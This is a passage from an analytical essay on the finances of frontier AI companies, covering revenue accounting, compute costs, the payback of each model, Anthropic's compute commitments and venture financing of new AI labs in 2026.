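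For a company that triples its revenue, this ratio is 1.65. OpenAI's was about 1.5, so growth alone can explain the gap. But a company may earn less than its run rate implies. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that most of Anthropic's customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet recorded, or about ten weeks of sales. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers it later found had broken its rules.

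The two companies also count sales through cloud companies differently, which makes their revenues harder to compare. When a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a marketing cost (gross reporting). OpenAI counts only the roughly 20 cents it receives from Microsoft (net reporting). Patience considers both methods defensible, since Anthropic treats itself as the seller and OpenAI treats Microsoft as the seller.

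Whether a company counts its partners' sales in full or net has a large effect on its reported revenue. In September 2026 news outlets widely reported that OpenAI had reached $70 billion in annualised revenue. Axios later reported that this figure counted partners' sales in full and that the net figure was about $20 billion lower. If the same ratio applied to the whole third quarter, OpenAI's revenue would have been about $14 billion on Anthropic's method, and Anthropic's lead would have been about 20% rather than 70%. If cloud companies kept 20% of what they sold for Anthropic, a figure chosen for illustration, net reporting would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about 10%. The choice of method barely affects growth rates as long as a company uses the same method throughout and the share of its sales that goes through partners stays about the same.

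### Subsidised use and customers with investors' money

Wang said that a company in the flywheel might subsidise its users to gain market share. Subscriptions are a likely place for such a subsidy, because heavy users pay the same fixed price as everyone else on their plan. Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written for Opus 5.5. At those prices, an agent that reads 300 tokens for every one it writes, as in Resolution's project, would cost $1,220 per million tokens written, before discounts for rereading the same text. If Anthropic's $200-a-month plan allowed that much use in a month, the subscriber would pay about a sixth of the list price.

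However, a discounted price can still cover the cost of running the model, because the list price can be far above that cost. Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about 15% of its revenue, so overall it charged more than its running costs. Subsidised plans may have introduced many programmers to Claude Code, but subscriptions brought in only 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year. Most of the revenue came from customers who paid for what they used.

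Most of the billion people who use OpenAI's ChatGPT each week pay nothing. By August 2026 its advertising business was bringing in about $1 billion a year, or around $1 a year per weekly user. User growth is therefore much weaker evidence of revenue growth for OpenAI than for a company that charges for every token.

Some paying customers may also be spending investors' money. Suppose an application company raises $100 million, spends $70 million of it on tokens, and sells its product for $50 million. The model developer records $70 million in revenue, but the product's users have paid only $50 million. If investors stopped funding such companies, the developer would lose sales even if its model were as good as before. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of its revenue depends on investors' money in this way. Its five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine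 months of 2026, but only 21% in the third quarter, so the company is becoming less dependent on a few buyers. More than 11,900 customers had each spent $100,000 or more in the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier, and many of them are presumably established businesses with revenue of their own.

A related worry is circular funding, in which a cloud company invests in an AI developer and the developer spends the money on the cloud company's chips. This inflates the cloud company's revenue rather than the developer's. Casado is relaxed about the practice, telling Latent Space that the internet companies of the 1990s laid fibre-optic cable that nobody used, whereas today there are "no dark GPUs", meaning no AI chips sitting idle. That is a good reply to the claim that demand is imaginary, but it doesn't show that anyone can afford the work at its full cost, because the chips may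 be busy with work for people who pay nothing or for a startup that is losing money.

### Chips for research or for customers

A developer with limited chips has to divide them between serving paying customers now and doing research that may attract more customers later. Wang described this as a real trade-off. Many of the best researchers want to put everything into AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks), but product revenue pays for their chips.

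Anthropic has used most of its compute for research and development. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Epoch AI estimates that the share for customers was about 40% in 2025. According to Podcast Digest, Rao said that Anthropic always reserves a minimum amount of compute for developing models, even though customers may get worse service as a result. Podcast Digest also attributes Anthropic's limits on heavy users to this policy, but that is its own interpretation, not something Rao said.

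The accounts give a rough idea of how expensive the policy could be. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. If enough customers had been waiting, moving $100 million of computing from research to inference could have brought in almost $700 million straight away. So either few customers were waiting at current prices, or Anthropic's managers expected research to be worth even more than that. The second explanation is consistent with Casado's argument. It is also consistent with a market in which customers leave for a better model, since a company that used all its chips to serve today's customers could lose many of them at the next release.

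Anthropic can partly avoid the choice by paying more for compute on short-term contracts, which accounted for about half of its compute spending in the third quarter. A startup that cannot raise enough money has to choose. Wang's example was Character.AI, whose founder Noam Shazeer wanted to build AGI and saw the company's popular chatbots partly as a source of data for it. The company had millions of users but had to pay for both the product and the research in 2023, when funding was much tighter. In August 2024 it licensed its technology to Google, and Shazeer returned there.

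## Whether revenue repays the cost of each model

A developer has to pay for its next model while the current one is still earning, and the next one usually costs far more. It can therefore lose money year after year even if every model it makes is a good investment. Bad investments can produce the same losses, so an outsider who sees only the company's total loss will struggle to tell whether its models are good investments.

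### Each model as its own company

In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the optimistic case on John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint. He suggested thinking of each model as a separate company. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, a commentary on the interview, quotes his example. A developer spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model earns $200 million in 2024. The model has earned twice what it cost, but the developer loses $800 million in 2024 because it also spends $1 billion that year training a successor.

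The table continues the example. Each model earns twice its cost in the year after it is trained, and costs ten times as much as the previous one until 2026, when training costs stop growing.

| Year | Spent on training the next model | Earned by the previous model | Developer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.1 billion | nothing | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $1 billion | $0.2 billion | −$0.8 billion |
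| 2025 | $10 billion | $2 billion | −$8 billion |
| 2026 | $10 billion | $20 billion | +$10 billion |

The losses of the first three years total $8.9 billion, and the developer more than recovers them in one year of level spending. If it had spent $100 billion on training in 2026 instead, it would have lost another $80 billion, even though every model so far had brought in twice what it cost.

If the $10 billion model earns back only 80% of its cost, the developer takes in $8 billion in 2026 and loses $2 billion, even with level training costs. It will keep losing $2 billion a year if later models do no better. The two earlier models made a combined profit of $1.1 billion, so one disappointing model leaves the developer with a net loss of $0.9 billion across all three. When costs grow tenfold with each model, the latest model always costs more than all the earlier ones combined, so past successes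 offer little protection.

The developer's result in any year follows from a short formula:

Result = *C* × (*r* − *g*)

*C* is the cost of the previous model, *r* is what that model earns per dollar of cost, and *g* is the next model's cost divided by *C*. The developer makes a profit in the year only when *r* is greater than *g*. If *g* is 10, a developer whose $1 billion model earns $2 billion loses $8 billion in the year, because it also spends $10 billion on the next model. A developer whose model has the same cost but earns only $0.8 billion loses $9.2 billion. The two losses are similar even though the first model earned twice its cost and the second did not recover its cost.

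This is why Casado's suspicion that many developers are "borrowing against the future" does not contradict Amodei. Both developers in the comparison are borrowing in this sense, since investors have to cover the gap until the next model brings in revenue. Amodei's argument explains how a sound company could report such losses, but it is not evidence that any particular company is sound.

A developer may also be unable to collect the profit from its earlier models, as it does in the table's profitable year, unless its competitors slow their spending too. The commentary on Amodei's interview points out that if developers stop training successors, open-source models will catch up and offer the same capability for much less. Holding spending level is less drastic, but it carries a similar risk if rivals keep increasing theirs.

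### Which costs belong to a model

As quoted, the example compares revenue with the cost of training alone, but running a model for customers also costs money. If inference takes half of the $200 million in revenue, the first model only breaks even. At Anthropic, serving customers cost about 15% of revenue in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the model in the example would have $170 million left.

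Research spending makes a bigger difference. Final training runs were 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. If the $100 million in Amodei's example covered only a final run, and that run had the same share, the total research compute would have cost more than $1 billion, and $200 million of revenue would repay less than a fifth of it. Amodei may well have meant the full cost of producing a model. But comparing revenue with the published cost of a training run makes a model look far more profitable than it was.

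Nobody can divide research costs neatly among models, because an experiment that fails for one model may save money on the next three. Revenue is also hard to divide, because a new version often reuses much of the work behind the old one. It is safer to compare everything a developer spends in one year with what it earns in the next.

### Why a model earns for only a short time

A model's owner has to earn back its cost before something better or cheaper replaces it. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some prices have fallen faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell about 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. At the average rate, it would have fallen less than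 50-fold over that period.

If the price of a given level of ability falls 13-fold a year, it halves about every three months. To match the price of newer models of equal ability, a model would have to sell for 28% of its launch price after six months and 8% after a year. If its owner cut the price this way and usage stayed the same, the model's lifetime revenue would be less than five months of revenue at the launch price. Nearly three-quarters of that lifetime revenue would come in the first six months.

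Real models do better than this for two reasons. Lower prices increase use, as they seem to have done when Anthropic cut the price of its top model in November 2025. Many customers also pay extra for the best model available, whereas Epoch AI's estimate tracks the price of a fixed level of ability. But a developer can charge that premium only while its model is near the top. After that, it can match the prices of newer models but not their costs, because much of the fall in prices presumably comes from newer models doing the same work with less computing.

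AI companies often replace their own models. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 5.5 in September 2026, with versions 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 in between. On average, a new version came out about every two months. Customers can keep using an older version, and the underlying training work may earn money through several versions, so the investment can keep bringing in revenue after a newer version comes out. But if prices keep falling at this rate, it still has to pay off within a year or two at most.

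### Anthropic's costs and revenue

Anthropic's prospectus, the document it published before selling shares to the public, provides a better test than a hypothetical example. The most useful measure is compute cost per dollar of revenue, which is spending on compute and infrastructure divided by revenue in the same period. Parekh reports that it fell from $2.51 in the first quarter of 2025 to $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026.

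| Anthropic | Compute cost per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1.59 | −$8.1 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $0.72 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $0.48 | +$0.97 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $0.58 | −$0.57 billion |

The 2025 figures follow from *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026), which gives operating expenses of $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute. Total operating expenses were well above the $9.7 billion in earlier press projections. The third-quarter ratio comes from *Anthropic更新招股书* (第一财经, 2026), and the first-quarter figures follow by subtraction.

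In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, about 15 cents on serving customers and 40 cents on research and development. The ratio fell largely because research spending, unlike the spending on serving customers, does not have to grow as fast as sales. In the formula, *r* overtook *g* in the second quarter. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million after paying for work on successors, which is more than Amodei's argument requires.

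The ratio would be slightly higher if Anthropic counted only its own share of sales through cloud partners. If that reduced revenue by 10%, the second-quarter ratio would be 53 cents instead of 48. Operating profit would not change, because the partners' share would be removed from costs too.

Anthropic's profit lasted one quarter. Rijo quotes the amended prospectus of 2 November 2026, which attributes the third-quarter loss of $567 million mainly to the $5.0 billion of short-term compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss is weak evidence about whether its models earn back their cost.

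The rise in compute costs matters more. Anthropic does not say how much extra it paid for the short-term capacity. If the premium was about 50%, the same chips under long contracts would have cost roughly $1.7 billion less, and compute costs would have stayed at about 48 cents per dollar of revenue. A smaller premium would account for only part of the increase. Price cuts also raised the ratio slightly by reducing revenue.

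Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15% between the second and third quarters. (Earlier press reports had put the third-quarter margin at 11%.) Adjusted profit rose slightly, to $2.5 billion, while revenue rose by $5.4 billion, so adjusted costs grew by about 95 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. If that continued, growth would add very little profit. But part of the cost was research for future models, and part was the premium on chips that Anthropic hopes to replace with cheaper ones.

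Anthropic's cash figures look stronger than its profits. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, while it spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, so over its entire history it had spent only about $9 billion more than it had earned.

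The low spending on equipment will not last. Tully explains that Anthropic is starting to buy chips for data centres that other companies operate, and that chips and other gear make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. A company counts rent on a chip as a cost in that quarter, but if it buys the chip, it pays up front and spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it. Anthropic's future profits will therefore depend partly on how long it assumes its chips will stay useful, and its cash flow may look worse than its profits for the first time.

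### Why the reported loss was $80.7 billion

The same prospectus shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, almost five times Anthropic's revenue. About $72.4 billion of the loss came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares on agreed terms.

In a simplified example, an investor lends a company $1 billion and can exchange the loan for shares at a price that values the company at $100 billion. If the company's value then rises to $300 billion, those shares are worth about $3 billion. The company records the loan as a debt at its current value, so a higher valuation produces a larger reported loss. Here the debt grows from $1 billion to $3 billion, and the company reports a $2 billion loss even though it hasn't paid anyone anything.

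The cost is real for existing shareholders, who promised investors part of the company at what turned out to be a low price. The investors record the matching gain. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Amazon reported a $12.3 billion increase in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares. But the revaluation changes how owners divide the company's value and doesn't affect whether its models earn back their cost.

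Parekh mentions another $8.8 billion of charges in the half-year from revaluing agreements to buy notes. Anthropic's operating loss for the period was only $693 million. Revaluation also accounted for $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter, and for roughly $34 billion of the net loss of about $42 billion in 2025. But the remaining $8 billion in 2025 was an ordinary operating loss, on revenue of $4.6 billion.

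### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's net loss of $60.4 billion in 2025 also came mostly from revaluing notes and shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Its operating loss, which excludes those revaluations, was $20.92 billion, or $1.60 per dollar of revenue.

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third (Landymore (2026), *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), when its revenue was $10 billion. 金融界 points out that the loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09. These figures leave out pay in shares, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter. Including it, OpenAI lost $1.35 per dollar of revenue, still less than in 2025.

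OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue shrank between the two quarters, but its total loss grew, because revenue rose by $3.3 billion and adjusted costs by $4.1 billion. Costs therefore rose by about $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. If that continued, the loss per dollar would keep shrinking towards 24 cents while the total loss kept growing. To reduce its total loss, OpenAI needs costs to rise by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of revenue. Anthropic has only just managed this, at 95 cents.

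ChatGPT's many free users explain some of the gap between the companies, but the scale of compute spending explains more. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. If its fourth-quarter revenue is $12.5 billion, in line with its run-rate revenue of about $50 billion, its revenue for the year will be about $35 billion. It would then spend about $1.43 on compute for each dollar of revenue, close to Anthropic's figure for 2025.

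OpenAI could reply with Amodei's argument that the losses pay for models that will earn more later. Comparing one year's costs with the next year's revenue gives a rough idea of how well that has worked so far. Anthropic spent $12.65 billion in total in 2025. It took in $33.2 billion in just the first nine months of 2026. If serving customers still cost 15% of revenue, about $28 billion was left, or about $2.20 for every dollar spent in 2025.

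OpenAI does worse even on an easier test that counts only research and development, on which it spent about $19 billion in 2025. Its cost of revenue, mostly for running models, was 57% of revenue that year. If that share holds in 2026, OpenAI will have about $15 billion left from its $35 billion of revenue, or just under 80 cents for each dollar it spent on research and development in 2025. It would break even on this test if the share fell to 45%, which is quite possible because running models keeps getting cheaper.

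These comparisons are crude. Some of the 2026 revenue came from models developed that same year, which makes the 2025 spending look better than it was. Some of OpenAI's research may also bring in revenue after 2026. But the gap between $2.20 and 80 cents is too large for accounting methods to explain. Anthropic's 2025 spending has paid for itself, and there is no sign yet that OpenAI's has.

### How much compute Anthropic has promised to buy

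Models earn money for a short time, but developers have to order chips well in advance. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). Forecasting that far ahead is very hard for a company whose run-rate revenue grew about sixteenfold in the year to July 2026.

Press reports give very different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments, because they count different contracts at different dates:

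| Total | Source document | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Draft prospectus, which the press reported in September 2026 | Deals with six partners: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI and AMD |
| $630 billion | Prospectus of 26 October | Seven contracts for infrastructure services and equipment leases |
| About $800 billion | Prospectus of 26 October | Outside readers' sum of the amounts for each compute partner |
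| $895.4 billion | Amended prospectus of 2 November | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute |

Almazora breaks down the September count by partner. It includes $161.2 billion in leases for equipment from Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon. It also includes up to $84.5 billion for xAI, most of which Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice. Tully's figure of $630 billion covers only the contracts under two headings in the October prospectus. Parekh and Mowshowitz both arrived at roughly $800 billion from the same prospectus, which left the overall total blank.

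New deals account for part of the increase. The November total includes a contract worth more than $100 billion with Oracle, which was not among the six partners in September. In the week between the two versions of the prospectus, the commitment to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. The latest total also covers contracts Anthropic signed after September and leases that have not started yet.

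Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is spread over many years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months from October 2026 and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with almost all of the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Contracts worth about $213.8 billion either let Anthropic withdraw or depend on unmet conditions, such as a partner financing a data centre. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without fixed amounts.

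Anthropic has no such way out of the remaining $680 billion or so. The draft prospectus describes the Google contract's terms: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." As Kahn stresses, Anthropic's customers have made few commitments of their own. Their $13.8 billion of contracted future spending would cover only a fifth of the next year's compute commitments.

### What happens if revenue falls short by a third

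Suppose the $69.8 billion due by September 2027 is Anthropic's whole compute bill for those twelve months. At the third-quarter ratio of 58 cents per dollar, that much compute would go with about $120 billion of revenue. Other costs, leaving out pay in shares, were about 27% of revenue in the third quarter. If revenue then comes in a third below plan, and Anthropic manages to cut its other costs by a third as well, the result depends on whether it can also cut its compute:

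| Billions of dollars | As planned | A third less revenue, fixed compute | A third less revenue, flexible compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 120 | 80 | 80 |
| Compute | 70 | 70 | 47 |
| Other costs | 33 | 22 | 22 |
| Result | +17 | −12 | +11 |

Anthropic would still make an $11 billion profit if its contracts were flexible, but it would lose $12 billion if they were fixed, or $23 billion if it also could not cut its other costs. It could use the spare chips for research or perhaps rent them out, though a slump in demand for AI would probably lower chip rental prices too.

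Anthropic's revenue would fall short by about a third if its sales stopped growing for a year. Its run-rate revenue was already $81 billion at the end of October 2026, so it would take in about $80 billion over that year. The company warns in its prospectus that growth will slow, possibly by a lot.

Anthropic could easily survive one such year. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its initial public offering has since raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic may not have received all of that money, because under its original prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), existing shareholders would sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds.

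Several flat years would be much more dangerous. If revenue stayed at $80 billion a year and other costs at $22 billion a year until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in about $340 billion and owe about $540 billion, including the $447.5 billion for compute. The $200 billion gap would use up most of its cash and credit, even if it had received all the money raised in the share sale. It could narrow the gap by withdrawing from some contracts. New investors might also help, but they would be hard to attract after four years without growth.

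Stock market investors are betting on a very different outcome. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at $111.50, up from an offer price of $83, and the company was briefly valued at more than $2 trillion (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). That valuation is about 200 times its annualized adjusted operating profit for the third quarter, so buyers at that price are paying almost entirely for models that do not exist yet.

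Amodei described the danger in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported his reasoning that a data centre takes one to two years to build and reserve, and that tenfold annual growth could in theory take Anthropic's revenue past $1 trillion in that time. If he bought $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, there was "no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt" (quoted on the personal blog jitendra.co). If a company's revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, after two years it would be a quarter of what the company had expected. He concluded that developers should plan for hundreds of billions of dollars of compute, and for trillions only once the revenue had arrived.

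Ordering too little capacity also costs money. Anthropic did so in the third quarter of 2026 and had to rent the rest at short notice. If the premium was around 50%, that mistake cost about $1.7 billion in the quarter, or nearly $7 billion at an annual rate, plus any sales it lost for lack of chips. Ordering too much, for revenue that then falls a third short, would cost $12 billion to $23 billion in a year. A developer that can't easily raise more money should therefore prefer to order too little, even though it may lose customers to a rival that can afford to order too much.

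## How venture financing changes when the first experiment costs a billion dollars

The fourth premise is that growth lets a company raise more money, and Anthropic fits it well. Its revenue more than doubled in each of the first two quarters of 2026. Its valuation before new investment rose from $350 billion to $900 billion in three months, according to the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly report by a data company and the US venture industry's association. But several much younger AI companies also raised $1 billion or more in 2026 without reporting any revenue. Their investors gave up part of the protection that venture capitalists usually get from investing a little at first and more only if the company makes progress.

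### Paying in stages to buy information

In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, Gompers (1995) studied 794 venture-backed firms and found that their investors gathered information periodically and kept the option to stop funding them. Investors checked more often in research-heavy industries with few tangible assets, where outsiders have the most trouble judging whether a company is spending its money well.

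Investors need this option because they are bad at predicting which startups will succeed. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) describes a large, successful venture firm whose partners rated every startup when they first invested. The correlation between those ratings and how the startups turned out was only 0.1. Nearly 60% of the firm's investments lost money.

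Suppose a project costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of creating a company worth $40 billion. Otherwise it is worth nothing. The expected gain is 5% of $40 billion, or $2 billion, so an investor who pays the whole cost at once expects a profit of $1 billion. Now suppose that a first stage costing $100 million exposes 80% of such projects as failures and never rejects a good one. The investor pays the other $900 million only for the 20% that pass:

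Expected outlay = $100 million + 20% × $900 million = $280 million

The expected gain is still $2 billion, because all the successes are among the projects that passed, each of which now has a 25% chance of succeeding. The expected profit rises from $1 billion to $1.72 billion.

A cheap first stage also makes long shots worth trying. In the model that Ewens and colleagues use, an investor will pay for the first stage only if the chance of passing it is at least:

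Lowest acceptable chance = *X* ÷ (*p* × *V* − *Y*)

*X* is the cost of the first stage, *Y* the cost of the second, *V* the value of a success, and *p* the chance of success after passing. With the numbers above, the lowest acceptable chance is 1.1%. It would rise to 9.1% if the first stage took $900 million of the $1 billion.

Cloud computing lowered the cost of early experiments for web companies, and investors responded by backing more founders who were young or inexperienced. Ewens and colleagues found that complex technologies, whose early experiments cost more and reveal less, received a smaller share of investment as a result. Companies that train large models have more in common with companies developing those technologies than with the web startups of 2008.

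### When small experiments reveal little

The benefit of staging shrinks as the first stage gets more expensive, and disappears if results appear only at full scale:

| Cost of the stage that exposes 80% of projects as failures | Expected outlay | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $280 million | $1.72 billion |
| $500 million | $600 million | $1.40 billion |
| $900 million | $920 million | $1.08 billion |
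| $1 billion (results only at full scale) | $1 billion | $1 billion |

AI research has features of both the top and the bottom of this table. Developers run most of their experiments at small scale and use scaling laws to forecast the loss of a much larger run. But Khatri and colleagues found that some training methods that outperformed others at small budgets fell behind at large ones. Investors also can't tell from a forecast of the loss whether anyone will pay for the model.

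An unreliable test can be worse than none. If the $100 million stage still stopped 80% of projects, but those included more than 36% of the would-be successes, the investor would do better to skip the test and pay the full $1 billion. Staging also costs investors more than it saves them if the company loses more than 36% of the $40 billion prize to a faster rival while it waits for its second payment.

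Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is deliberately close to the bottom row. The company said at its launch that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. Its investors can review research results along the way, but they will not see whether customers want the product until the end.

### Why investors pay up front anyway

Funding a company in stages has a weakness that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call financing risk. A company may pass its first test just when investors have stopped funding its industry, and go bankrupt even though nothing is wrong with it. Investors can protect it by giving it more money at the start, but then abandoning it after a failed test costs them more.

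In the worked example, staging remains the better plan with a $100 million first stage unless the chance of a funding drought is above about 40%. That threshold falls to 21% with a $500 million first stage and to 4% with a $900 million one. The more a company has to spend before it can show results, the more sense it makes to give it all the money at once. A billion-dollar first round can therefore be a rational response to expensive experiments, and does not necessarily mean that investors have lost their discipline.

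Paying up front can also make a project cheaper. *Flexibility Versus Agency* (Roth, 2018) weighs this saving against the value of waiting and the greater risk that managers misuse the money. AI companies can save a lot this way because chips cost less under long contracts. But the saving alone is too small to justify paying up front. In the example, a company that raised money in stages and paid 50% more for everything would expect to spend $420 million, still far below $1 billion.

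Founders' bargaining power may matter as much as any of this. Founders dislike being shut down after one bad result, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note that some look for investors who will provide more of the money at the start. In 2026 a famous AI researcher could choose among many investors, and an investor who insisted on small instalments was likely to lose the deal.

### Late-stage sums for early-stage companies

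Venture firms used to separate early-stage investors, who judge people and ideas, from growth investors, who judge sales figures and invest larger sums. Wang told Latent Space that a large AI model company needs both from the beginning, because investing in one is still a bet on a technical founder but already takes growth-stage sums. Casado said that most such deals are now a hybrid of the two, whichever firm leads them.

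The venture firms Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins each invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999, according to *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* by Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf. Discovery Loop's first round, $1.2 billion, was 48 times as large as those two investments combined.

Wang described negotiating contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars perhaps six months after a company's founding. The startup and its chip supplier negotiate the price of the chips and any shares for the supplier, and may also discuss whether the supplier will help sell the startup's product. Few founders at that stage have negotiated such contracts before, so venture firms now employ people to help them.

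The announced size of a funding round is often more than the company receives at the time. According to PitchBook and NVCA, many of the largest rounds are paid in instalments or include money that investors had already promised. Of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May 2026, $15 billion came from earlier commitments. The published valuation is usually based on the highest price anyone paid in the round, and some investors pay less.

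Instalments can restore the benefits of staging, but only if investors can withhold them after a bad result. If the company receives the money on fixed dates regardless of results, the investors have committed all of it. A compute contract can also undo the benefit. Suppose the startup in the example uses its first payment to sign a non-cancellable contract for $400 million of chips. The investors can still refuse to pay, but then the startup defaults. If they fund the contract, their expected outlay rises from $280 million to $600 million.

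### What the new research companies raised

Three neolabs, young research companies that raise very large sums before they have a product, completed rounds of $1 billion or more between October and December 2026:

| | Flapping Airplanes | Mirendil | Discovery Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded or launched | late 2025 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| First round | $180 million | $200 million | $1.2 billion |
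| Second round | $1 billion | $1 billion | none yet |
| Latest valuation | $6 billion | undisclosed; $5 billion in press reports | not announced |
| Staff | not announced | 20 at launch | 43 |
| Product | none | Lor, a platform for automated research | early results, shared with a few companies |

The figures for Flapping Airplanes come from Stanciuc, those for Discovery Loop from Dean, and those for Mirendil from *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026). Mirendil has not disclosed any revenue.

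Flapping Airplanes and Mirendil raised money in stages, while Discovery Loop received all of its money at once. The first rounds at Flapping Airplanes and Mirendil provided about 15% and 17%, respectively, of what they have raised so far, not much more than the 10% in the worked example.

It is less clear what the investors learned in between. Mirendil published its main evidence, a model that one researcher trained with AI agents, on 21 October, but the press had already reported talks about the $1 billion round in September. The investors may have seen early results in private, but they had at most one completed project to go on. That project provided evidence that the method works, but not about whether customers will pay for it. Flapping Airplanes had nine months between its rounds and still has nothing on sale.

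Valuations give a rough estimate of how uncertain the first stage was. In the model of Ewens and colleagues, where competing investors pay exactly what a company is worth, its value rises between rounds by a factor of one divided by its chance of passing the first stage. Flapping Airplanes was worth about $1.5 billion in January and, if the $6 billion includes the new money, $5 billion just before the October round. This 3.3-fold rise implies a 30% chance of passing. Mirendil's $1 billion valuation in June, which SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026) also reports, and the $5 billion reported in the press imply a 25% chance.

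But the same calculation implies that Anthropic had roughly a 40% chance of passing whatever test it faced between February and May 2026. That is implausibly low for a company whose revenue was doubling every quarter. Its value rose mostly because its prospects improved and investors competed for its shares. Competition among investors probably explains some of the neolabs' gains too, so their higher valuations are only weak evidence of scientific progress.

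If Flapping Airplanes is valued at $6 billion and has a 10% chance of success, and is otherwise worth nothing, a success has to be worth $60 billion for the latest investors to break even on average. It would have to be worth more if the company sells additional shares along the way, as it almost certainly will.

Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI, three older neolabs, each raised $2 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator*. Safe Superintelligence raised another $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026). That was more than twice what it had raised the year before, though it had not released a product. Thinking Machines had released its model Inkling in July, but the model was well behind the frontier. An investor could reasonably prefer Safe Superintelligence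 because it had not yet released anything that fell short of expectations, but its fundraising success did not come from growth in users or revenue.

### Where the money went in 2026

US startups raised $412.7 billion in about 9,600 deals in the first half of 2026, more money than in all of 2025. PitchBook and NVCA report that AI companies received 86% of the money, and that 87.5% went into rounds of $100 million or more. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that the US total reached $515.8 billion by the end of September, with 82.7% going to AI.

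The difference between those totals gives about $103 billion for the third quarter, of which AI companies received roughly 69%. The US total had been $267 billion in the first quarter and about $146 billion in the second, so it looks as if the boom was fading. Most of the decline, however, comes from a few giant rounds:

| US venture funding in 2026 | Total | Without the giant rounds |
|---|---|---|
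| First quarter | $267 billion | $71 billion, without the five largest deals |
| Second quarter | $146 billion | $81 billion, without Anthropic's $65 billion |
| Third quarter | $103 billion | $103 billion |

PitchBook and NVCA put the five largest deals of the first quarter at $195.6 billion, including OpenAI's $122 billion round. Huxiu reports that no giant round followed in the third quarter, but a record 27 companies worldwide raised $1 billion or more. Money for very large projects was reaching more companies, which matters for the fifth premise, that whoever can raise the most can outspend its rivals.

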